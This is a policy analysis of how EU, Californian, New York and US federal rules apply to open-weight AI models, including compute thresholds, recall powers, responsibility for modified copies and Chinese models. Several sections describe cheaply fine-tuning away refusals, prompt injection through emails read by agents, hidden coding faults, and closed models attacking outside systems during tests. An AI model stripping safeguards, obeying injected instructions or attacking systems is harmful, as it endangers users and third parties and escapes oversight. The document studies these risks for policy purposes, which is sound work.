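C ≈ 6 × P × D

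where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about two calculations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust it.

- Wren: 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴
- Heron: 6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁵

| Duty | Wren, published | Wren, if it were closed | Heron, published |
|---|---|---|---|
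| Technical documentation (Article 53(1)(a)) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for other companies (Article 53(1)(b)) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy (Article 53(1)(c)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training summary (Article 53(1)(d)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative (Article 54) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission (Article 52) | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

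The exemption spares Wren's developer some paperwork but no safety tests, because a closed model of the same size wouldn't need them either.

The company must notify the Commission about Heron within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that Heron poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument.

Wren could also lose its exemption. The Commission can designate a model below the line as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's test results, number of users and access to tools, according to a European Commission Q&A page. Wren would then have the same duties as Heron, and the company would have to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

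### Which licences qualify

Under the guidelines, a qualifying licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must publish the weights, a description of the architecture and enough information for people to use the model. This test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires the training code and a detailed description of the data. DeepSeek R1 fails that definition but would probably pass the EU's licence test.

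The guidelines are less clear about restrictions on use. One paragraph allows only conditions about crediting the developer and sharing the model on similar terms. Another also allows safety conditions that are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory, and that address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The table applies both paragraphs to some clauses that Wren's developer might put in its licence.

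| Clause | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use Wren to make weapons or malware | Passes | It addresses a serious danger and treats everyone alike |
| Nobody may use Wren in healthcare | Probably fails | It also bans harmless uses, such as writing appointment letters |
| Only researchers may use Wren | Fails | The guidelines rule out research-only licences |
| Companies with more than 50 million monthly users need a separate licence | Fails | The guidelines rule out limits based on the number of users |

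A model loses the exemption if even one clause of its licence fails to meet the requirements. Kimi K3's licence has extra conditions for hosting businesses and large commercial products, so K3 probably doesn't qualify even though anyone can download it. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

The developer also can't charge for the model, and the guidelines define charging broadly. A model doesn't qualify if its licence is free for universities but not for businesses, if people must buy support to use it, or if it is available only on the developer's own website and that site charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts as charging, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security and makes no money from it.

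Developers can sell optional extras, such as technical support or a premium version, as long as the model remains free. They can also check the identity of people who download it, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country. But a developer that gives the weights only to hand-picked researchers would probably lose the exemption, because the guidelines require the model to be available to anyone interested.

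### The Code of Practice

Providers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under Article 55. Providers that don't sign it must show this another way and, according to the guidelines, may receive more requests for information and access.

The code's safety and security chapter covers both open-weight and closed models. Özcan and colleagues report that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users.

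Under the July 2025 version of the chapter, signatories must also build safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. This is hard to do with open weights, since people can remove trained refusals in minutes. Signatories must also protect the weights from theft, but only until they publish or securely delete them.

After publishing Heron, the company could keep testing it, because the file doesn't change. It could also watch public forums for signs of misuse and warn users about new dangers. But it couldn't add a filter to other people's copies, limit who used them or correct a fault in them. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would know only about those that became public or that someone told it about.

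The Commission's first list of signatories to the code of practice, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported. None of the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models was on the list. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign if they offer their models in the EU.

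### Powers to test a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and evaluate it. Each request must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the details. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

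The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and as much access as the developer's own staff have. It can also have the developer switch off logging so it can't see what testers do. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and must take into account any contracts they had with AI providers in the previous 12 months.

For open-weight models, these powers would be most useful for a version the developer kept private, such as one without refusal training, or for testing a model before its weights are released.

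### What recall could mean

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, if a model breaks the rules or poses a systemic risk, the Commission can tell its provider to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

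The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, which are finished products, not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market. Recalling it means trying to disable it or get it back from the organisations using it.

If Heron were closed, the company could recall it by switching off its service in the EU. With the weights public, the company could delete its own download page, ask Hugging Face to do the same, stop offering Heron through its API and urge users to switch to a safer model, but it couldn't delete copies that others had already downloaded. Article 93 also applies to providers, not to people who have merely downloaded the file, although someone who substantially changes a model can become a provider.

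The Act doesn't say whether these steps would be enough to comply with a recall. The Commission could reasonably ask the company to do everything in its power, but no more. A fine could punish the company for ignoring the request and might make other developers more careful.

Stopping a dangerous open-weight model before publication would be far more effective than acting afterwards. The July regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. Officials could have some warning of a model like Heron, because the company must notify the Commission as soon as it knows the model will cross the threshold.

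Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers models before their release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 55 also requires providers to address risks from a model's development, which supports the broader reading.

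The dispute began with closed models that attacked outside systems during tests, but it may matter more for open-weight models, because acting after release would usually be too late.

### Enforcement and amendments so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that weren't already in informal contact with the office. Some of the 30-plus providers probably publish open-weight models, but the Commission hasn't released the full list.

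The publicly known cases involve closed models. In September, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced action against any open-weight model provider.

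The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy group, that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but didn't change the open-source exemption. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) describes the main duties for general-purpose models as generally unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the larger changes. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, until at least December 2027. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual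 abuse material or sexual content showing people without their consent. The Act's bans also apply to systems released under an open-source licence.

Providers have until August 2027 to comply for any model they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days after the cut-off, so the rules applied to it immediately.

### Is the line in the right place?

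One objection is that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold burdens open developers. Heron's developer gives its model away, but it has the same safety duties as a company that earns billions from a closed model, and less control over what happens after release.

Few small developers can afford to cross the line, however. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40% of that speed in practice would need

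10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 6.9 million hours. Spread across many chips at an illustrative $2 an hour, that costs roughly $14 million. A company with that budget can usually pay for some testing. A group of universities using a free public supercomputer might not be able to.

More developers will cross a fixed compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act in the United States would set its threshold ten times higher than the EU's. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, and would need to do so if the threshold started to cover many models no longer near the frontier.

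Other critics worry about capable models that fall below the Act's compute threshold. gpt-oss-120b, trained with less than 8 × 10²⁴ calculations, would be one of them, unless that total omits other computation that counts toward the threshold. If so, the Act would have let OpenAI publish the weights without running its malicious fine-tuning test, in which the model outscored experts on written questions about biological threats.

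Distillation (training on another model's answers) makes the number of calculations a weaker guide to ability. The guidelines count the work of generating private training text, but not the work of training the model that wrote it. Suppose Wren's developer spent 10²⁶ calculations training a closed model with 400 billion weights, and then used it to write one trillion of Wren's 15 trillion training tokens. Writing that text would take about

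2 × (400 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³

calculations. Wren's total would rise from 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 3.5 × 10²⁴, still far below the line, although it had learned from a much larger model.

Developers also calculate their own training compute, and the guidelines accept an error of up to 30%. A company could report 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. Uuk describes an open letter asking the EU to develop the ability to check such figures.

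Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the Act could create a two-tier system, with strict checks on closed models and minimal oversight of similarly capable open-weight ones. A capable model could indeed escape testing, but the open-source exemption isn't the main reason. Without the exemption, Wren's developer would have to document any tests it ran, but it still wouldn't be required to run any.

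Testing more models would require a lower compute threshold or more designations of individual models based on their capabilities. Designation works poorly for open-weight models if the Commission waits to see how many people use them, because those people will already have the weights. A better rule would require developers to run a short set of standard capability tests before publishing models somewhat below the threshold. Only models with worryingly high scores would need the full evaluation, so most open developers would have little extra work.

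## Who answers for a modified copy

In a hypothetical case, a company publishes a model's weights. A programmer fine-tunes a copy until it stops refusing requests, then posts the modified version online. A hosting business runs that version and sells access to it, and a customer uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The customer has committed a crime, but what the other three should have done is less clear, because each controlled only part of what happened.

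| | Could foresee | Could test | Could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That someone would remove the refusals, but not who or why | How well an altered Kestrel can hack | The release, but little afterwards |
| Programmer | That people would ask the copy for things Kestrel refuses | Whether the refusals had gone | The posting of the altered file |
| Host | That an unrestricted model would attract some misusers | How the copy behaves on its own service | Requests that its filters or staff catch |

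The developer can run the most useful test once, before anyone else has the model file. The programmer who modifies the model knows exactly what changed but may be a student with no way to measure the model's hacking skill. The company hosting the modified copy can see the customer's requests as they arrive.

### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was the fullest early attempt to divide this responsibility. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million in computing. Kestrel has 500 billion weights and learned from 50 trillion tokens, so by the formula in the EU's guidelines its training took 1.5 × 10²⁶ calculations. At an illustrative $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, that would cost about $208 million, which puts Kestrel above both thresholds.

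Under the bill, a copy of such a model, altered or not, was a "covered model derivative". Someone who fine-tuned a copy became a developer with their own duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, had the same computing threshold but no $10 million test. At the illustrative price, 3 × 10²⁵ calculations cost about $42 million, so a company could have spent $30 million retraining Kestrel and the duties would have stayed with the original developer.

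The definition of a derivative also had a gap that the legislature is very unlikely to have intended. It included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded a copy fine-tuned for $50 but included one altered without any training.

Before training Kestrel, its developer would have needed a written safety protocol with tests for both the model and its derivatives. The protocol would have had to explain how the tests allowed for later changes, including the removal of safeguards. The developer could not have released Kestrel if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An attack on one hospital would probably not have qualified, though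 ordinary negligence law would still apply.

The shutdown duty was narrower. The developer had to be able to stop training and switch off Kestrel and any derivatives it controlled, but not copies on other people's computers. Publishing the weights therefore reduced this duty without reducing what the developer had to consider before release.

### The objections and the veto

Meta and other developers of open models opposed the bill, objecting that they would have to answer for changes made by strangers when nobody can test every possible change in advance. But the bill required only reasonable care. In judging that care, a court would have considered how thoroughly the developer investigated the risks and how its protocol compared with those for similar models. It might have excused a developer for missing an ingenious new method of misuse, but probably not for failing to expect that someone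 would remove the model's refusals. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss a year later showed that a developer can check the most obvious changes.

The objection still has some force because "reasonable" had no settled meaning for open weights. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm could reach 10% of the computing cost, or about $21 million for Kestrel. A cautious company might have kept its model closed because it couldn't predict how a court would rule.

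Other critics attacked the shutdown duty as a "kill switch". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that programmers would hesitate to build on software that might be deleted. The final text addressed most of this concern because it didn't require the developer to disable anyone else's copy. Customers of the developer's own API could have lost access overnight, as customers of any closed model can.

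The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the bill would apply to every large model regardless of its potential for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, citing a similar concern about which models it covered, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). He argued in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored where people would use a model. Size is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows roughly how large a model will be before training starts, when nobody can yet test what it can do.

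### SB 53

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish and report information but doesn't forbid any release. MultiState (2025) called it the first of its kind because it puts duties on the companies that develop models instead of on "deployers", such as businesses that use AI to deal with customers.

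The law covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which is also the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Every covered developer must publish a report on each new model, giving its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and publish and follow a framework for managing it. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller covered developer that published Kestrel without a report would break the law but wouldn't face this penalty.

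The method of release makes almost no difference. The law defines deploying a model as making it available "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which clearly includes publishing weights. Kestrel's developer would have to produce the same report for a download as for an API, by the day of release. But the law doesn't specifically require the report to cover how Kestrel behaves once someone has removed its refusals, and that behavior matters far more for a download than for an API.

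It is less clear when the laws cover someone who alters a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the 10²⁶ total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's law, which uses the same definition, covers them. However, both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train the model. The programmer who altered Kestrel used a tiny fraction of that amount, so the most natural reading is that neither law covers him.

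That reading has two odd results. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total passes the threshold although neither company passed it alone. The finished model would be a frontier model without a frontier developer, unless a court attributed the whole total to the second company. A company already covered by the law because of its own models would also have to publish a report before releasing a substantially modified Kestrel, while a start-up that made the same changes would not.

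Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The hospital attack probably wouldn't count. The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets the same high minimum for deaths, injuries and damage as the FRONTIER Act, and it includes cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, whereas the customer was directing this one. Even after a far worse incident, Kestrel's developer might never learn that the attacker had used an altered copy of its model.

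### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments removed several of the stricter parts, including the ban on large developers deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the yearly outside audit, and the coverage of models distilled from a frontier model.

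The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text, copies most of California's definitions, so publishing weights also counts as deployment in New York. It differs mainly in reporting and enforcement.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
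| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration of large developers | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Specific protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No, the amendments removed it |

The New York law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A copy of Kestrel running on a server in Manhattan could bring the model within the law even if its developer had no office in the state. But the law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and Kestrel's developer could name three other people.

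The state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the Act, including extra reporting requirements. It could use that power to ask developers of open-weight models for test results from versions without refusals, which neither state's law specifically requires.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override both state laws, but it had not done so by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main federal attempts so far as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute. The order, issued in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

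In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, as targets. States could still regulate deployers and users.

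This would make the legal meaning of "developer" important for modified copies. A state might be unable to make the programmer report his changes if courts considered him a developer, but it could if they considered him a deployer or user. On 19 November Trahan proposed instead that state laws more protective than the federal one should survive. That version has a better chance than it had in July because Democrats take control of the House in January. However, Broadband Breakfast notes that it leaves open who would decide which laws are more protective.

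### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes legally responsible as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model with systemic risk.

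Fine-tuning that adjusts all of a model's weights takes about as much computing per token as the original training, so a modifier reaches the rule's threshold by using roughly a third as many tokens. For Kestrel, that would be nearly 17 trillion. The table compares a job of that size with smaller ones, at the same illustrative chip price.

| Change to Kestrel | Tokens | Calculations | Cost | Share of original training |
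|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 10 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | $42 | 0.00002% |
| Teaching a subject missing from its training | 305 million | 9 × 10²⁰ | $1,300 | 0.0006% |
| A million-dollar attack | 240 billion | 7 × 10²³ | $1 million | 0.5% |
| SB 1047's line | 10 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ | $42 million | 20% |
| The EU's line | 16.7 trillion | 5 × 10²⁵ | $69 million | 33% |

The first row assumes 300 training steps of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*. The second uses the amount of text in that study's fine-tuning attack, and the third uses the minimum budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss test. All three fall far below both thresholds. The programmer could remove Kestrel's refusals more than 1.6 million times before using as much computing as the EU rule requires.

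The one-third threshold sensibly spares hobbyists and small businesses while covering a company that has put so much training into someone else's model that the result is practically new. But it is based on the amount of computing used, and a dangerous change can take very little. The threshold also applies to each modifier separately, so three companies could each add 30% in turn without any of them becoming a provider.

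Below the computing threshold, the programmer has none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Some of the Act's other rules can still apply if he or the host offers the altered copy as a finished product. The EU's new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, for instance, depends on what a system produces, not on how much computing went into it. A similar rule could close part of the gap for modified models by requiring anyone who knowingly removes the safeguards from a model with systemic risk and publishes the result to label the file and name the original.

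A duty to label modified copies would have to be light, because researchers remove a model's refusals for legitimate studies and harmless fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. An anonymous programmer could ignore the duty, but labels would help hosting sites and businesses that want to know what they are downloading.

### Licences and hosts

Kestrel's developer could write a licence that forbids removing its safeguards. That won't deter someone willing to attack a hospital, and the programmer may be anonymous or live abroad. The host is easier to hold to a licence because it has an address, income and a reputation. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already has extra conditions for hosting businesses. A developer could use such conditions to make hosts filter requests, check who their customers are and refuse to run copies without safeguards.

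The developer would still have to discover a breach and be willing to sue. California and New York require the developer's published report to list its restrictions on use, but neither state's law requires the developer to enforce them. A licence also can't settle who is legally responsible. SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted the developer's liability under the bill to someone in return for using its products, so Kestrel's developer could not have avoided that liability by making every downloader accept it.

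Hosting companies can also set their own policies. A website that distributes model files can remove altered copies or require labels, though the two altered models in the counter-terrorism pilot came from mainstream sites. A company that runs models for customers can do much more. In the hospital case, that company was the only one of the three that could have noticed the attack as it happened.

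A careful host can lose customers to a less careful one, and an attacker can avoid hosts altogether by renting chips and running the model privately. SB 1047 would have made cloud companies check the identity only of customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, so a $42 fine-tuning job would not have triggered the check.

### Duties on deployers instead

Newsom, in his veto message, and Oktenli, in defending the American exemption, both favour paying more attention to how people use a model. A deployer can test the finished product and switch it off if something goes wrong, but the original developer can do neither for a downloaded copy. This is a strong argument for giving the host in the Kestrel case some legal duties, such as keeping records and responding to obvious signs of an attack.

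The case for holding deployers responsible works less well as a reason to relieve the developer of its own responsibility. If the customer had run the altered Kestrel on rented chips, the attacker would have been the only deployer. Deployers are also badly placed to find out how dangerous a model could become. Most small businesses would skip a worst-case test, and if a thousand businesses each paid $1 million for one, they would spend $1 billion to learn roughly what the developer could have found out for $1 million.

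The developer's responsibility could then depend on what it did before release. If it had tested an altered Kestrel, found it poor at hacking and published the results, it would have a good defence even if the test had missed something. If it had tested only whether Kestrel refused, it would have ignored the near certainty that someone would remove the refusals.

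## Restricting models that are already published

No government can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, but most people who use the weights depend on a company that a government can regulate. They need somewhere to download the file, and they usually have to rent computers to run a large model. In 2026 the American debate has been mainly about Chinese models, because Chinese developers lead in open weights and no American law can stop them from publishing.

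### What a government can still reach

| Where the rule applies | What it can do | Does it reach a private copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites, such as Hugging Face | Stop new downloads from the best-known sources | No |
| Cloud providers | Stop them running the model or renting out chips for it | Only if the owner needs rented chips and the provider notices |
| Government purchasing | Keep the model out of agencies and their contractors | Only inside those organisations |
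| Business use | Ban the model in some industries, or make companies disclose it | In law, yes, but officials have to find out about it |
| Imports | Block paid services, contracts and products | Hardly ever |

Import rules work badly for downloadable models because a download doesn't pass through customs. They can stop a company from paying for Moonshot's API, since authorities can look for a contract and a bank transfer, but a free download may leave neither.

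A rule for cloud providers would be more effective for large models than for small ones. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so it needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, buying them would cost $540,000, while renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $36 an hour. Most people who want their own copy of K3 will therefore rent chips, and the United States can regulate American cloud companies. The much smaller gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip, which a small business could buy.

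A cloud company knows which models it offers to customers, but it doesn't normally know what customers run on the chips they rent. A strict rule would therefore require it to inspect customers' files or rely on their word.

### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had opened the investigation in April. Their staff collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics.

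Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the investigators learned about the three companies. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American providers' computers. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as using at least $5,000 of computing. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

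Three companies can't show how common this is, and the committees call them illustrative. As broader evidence, the committees cite Chinese models' 41% share of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a file many times while another downloads it once and runs it all year. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, provides better evidence. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers shop around, so they may favour cheap models more than other companies do. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly" on American models.

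### What ordinary tests may miss

The committees found that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". One piece of evidence is research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. A company choosing a coding model would probably test it on everyday programming tasks and miss this problem.

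CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time when the request contained nothing sensitive, and about 27% of the time when the request said the customer was in Tibet. A tester would have no reason to mention Tibet without already suspecting this problem. Even then, the tester would need more than 400 answers to each kind of request for a good chance of confirming a difference of that size.

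CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this. Training a model to follow Chinese content rules might have made it worse, as a side effect, at tasks it associates with forbidden subjects. The code is equally insecure whether or not the fault was intended, but the cause matters for policy because American models could have similar accidental faults. Published weights let outside researchers look inside Qwen or DeepSeek for such faults.

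Ordinary security tests do catch some weaknesses. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. An attacker might hide such instructions in an email that the agent reads while working for someone else. A bank can test for this weakness before it gives a model access to customers' accounts.

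### Security and dependence are different problems

The committees' findings cover harm by attackers, faults in the models, reliance on Chinese suppliers and the copying of American models. Keeping Chinese models out of American businesses would help with some of these problems far more than others.

| Concern | Evidence | What a ban on business use would change |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use the models | Z.ai's latest model can build complete exploits | Very little |
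| The models have hidden faults | Less secure code on sensitive topics | A lot, for the businesses covered |
| Companies come to depend on China | Widespread use, low prices and new licence conditions | A lot, but companies would pay more for AI |
| Chinese developers copy American models | A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI | It would cut the rewards of copying, but not stop it |

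The most serious evidence concerns attackers. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the committees say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The committees also cite an estimate that $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's model from roughly 95% to 3–6%. Replacing Qwen on Airbnb's help desk would not prevent attacks like those in South Korea.

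The chairmen write that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as hacking. But their comparison is with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was five months old at the time, so it shows a lag only slightly shorter than six months. A model five months behind could now do more damage than before.

The chairmen compare dependence on Chinese AI with dependence on network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to remove, because people can alter and rename them and build them into other products without saying where they came from. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission,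 reports more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face.

The comparison with Huawei is right about tracing but weaker about control. Huawei could stop supplying spare parts and updates, but a downloaded model keeps working on its user's computers whatever the Chinese government decides. Replacing a model may also be easier than the chairmen suggest. DoorDash told the investigators that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

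A company that always wants the newest model still depends on its developer. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also describe heavy losses at Chinese developers, which state investment funds and subsidised computing help to cover. If that support ended, prices would probably rise. According to Luong, low prices and open release reinforce each other, because more people adopt the models, their adaptations improve the models, and the improvements attract more people. An American company could benefit from the same process if it published a model that was good and cheap enough.

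### What the committees recommend

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) covers several of the report's 12 recommendations, including a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The committees would also bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver, from federal systems and contract work. They want the government to test Chinese models systematically.

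These restrictions would leave most private companies free to use the models. That seems reasonable given the evidence about hidden faults, since a strange answer from a holiday-rental chatbot does much less harm than one from software that controls a power station. The waiver would matter for researchers, because an agency can't test a model it isn't allowed to run.

The bill of materials would make the other rules easier to enforce. An agency can ban Moonshot's models, but it can't apply the ban to Composer 2 if it doesn't know what Composer 2 is made from. A supplier could still lie, or might not know what its model is made from if it bought the model from someone else.

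Supporting American open-weight models would address dependence on Chinese ones more directly than any ban. In the most recent independent ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Top House Republicans urge Trump to back cheaper US AI models* (2026) reports that the chairmen are calling for the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to its computers and for agencies to buy their products. This would give companies an alternative to Chinese models, but it would also give attackers more capable open-weight models to download.

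### What the White House has considered

The Trump administration has discussed restrictions on Chinese models for more than a year. According to Axios, in 2025 it considered an executive order that would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. No host can guarantee that any model is secure, so the order would have come close to a ban on hosting. It would also have discouraged companies from running Qwen on American computers, which is one of the safer ways to use it because customers' data never goes to Alibaba.

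The Commerce Department also considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which mainly limits what people can supply to a named company, such as chips, and does not generally stop them from using what the company gives away. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a listing as blocking American access to the laboratories' technology without a licence, which overstates the effect on published weights. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its Chinese name Zhipu, and Americans can still download its models. A listing does lead cautious companies to avoid the developer, and it makes hardware harder for the developer to buy.

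Supply-chain rules would suit the purpose better because they apply to the American customer. These rules, which date from Trump's first term, let the Commerce Department ban dealings in technology from countries it considers adversaries. The department used them against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. But the emergency-powers law behind the rules doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. That limit helped TikTok defeat the first attempt to ban it, in 2020. It is an open question whether model weights count as informational materials.

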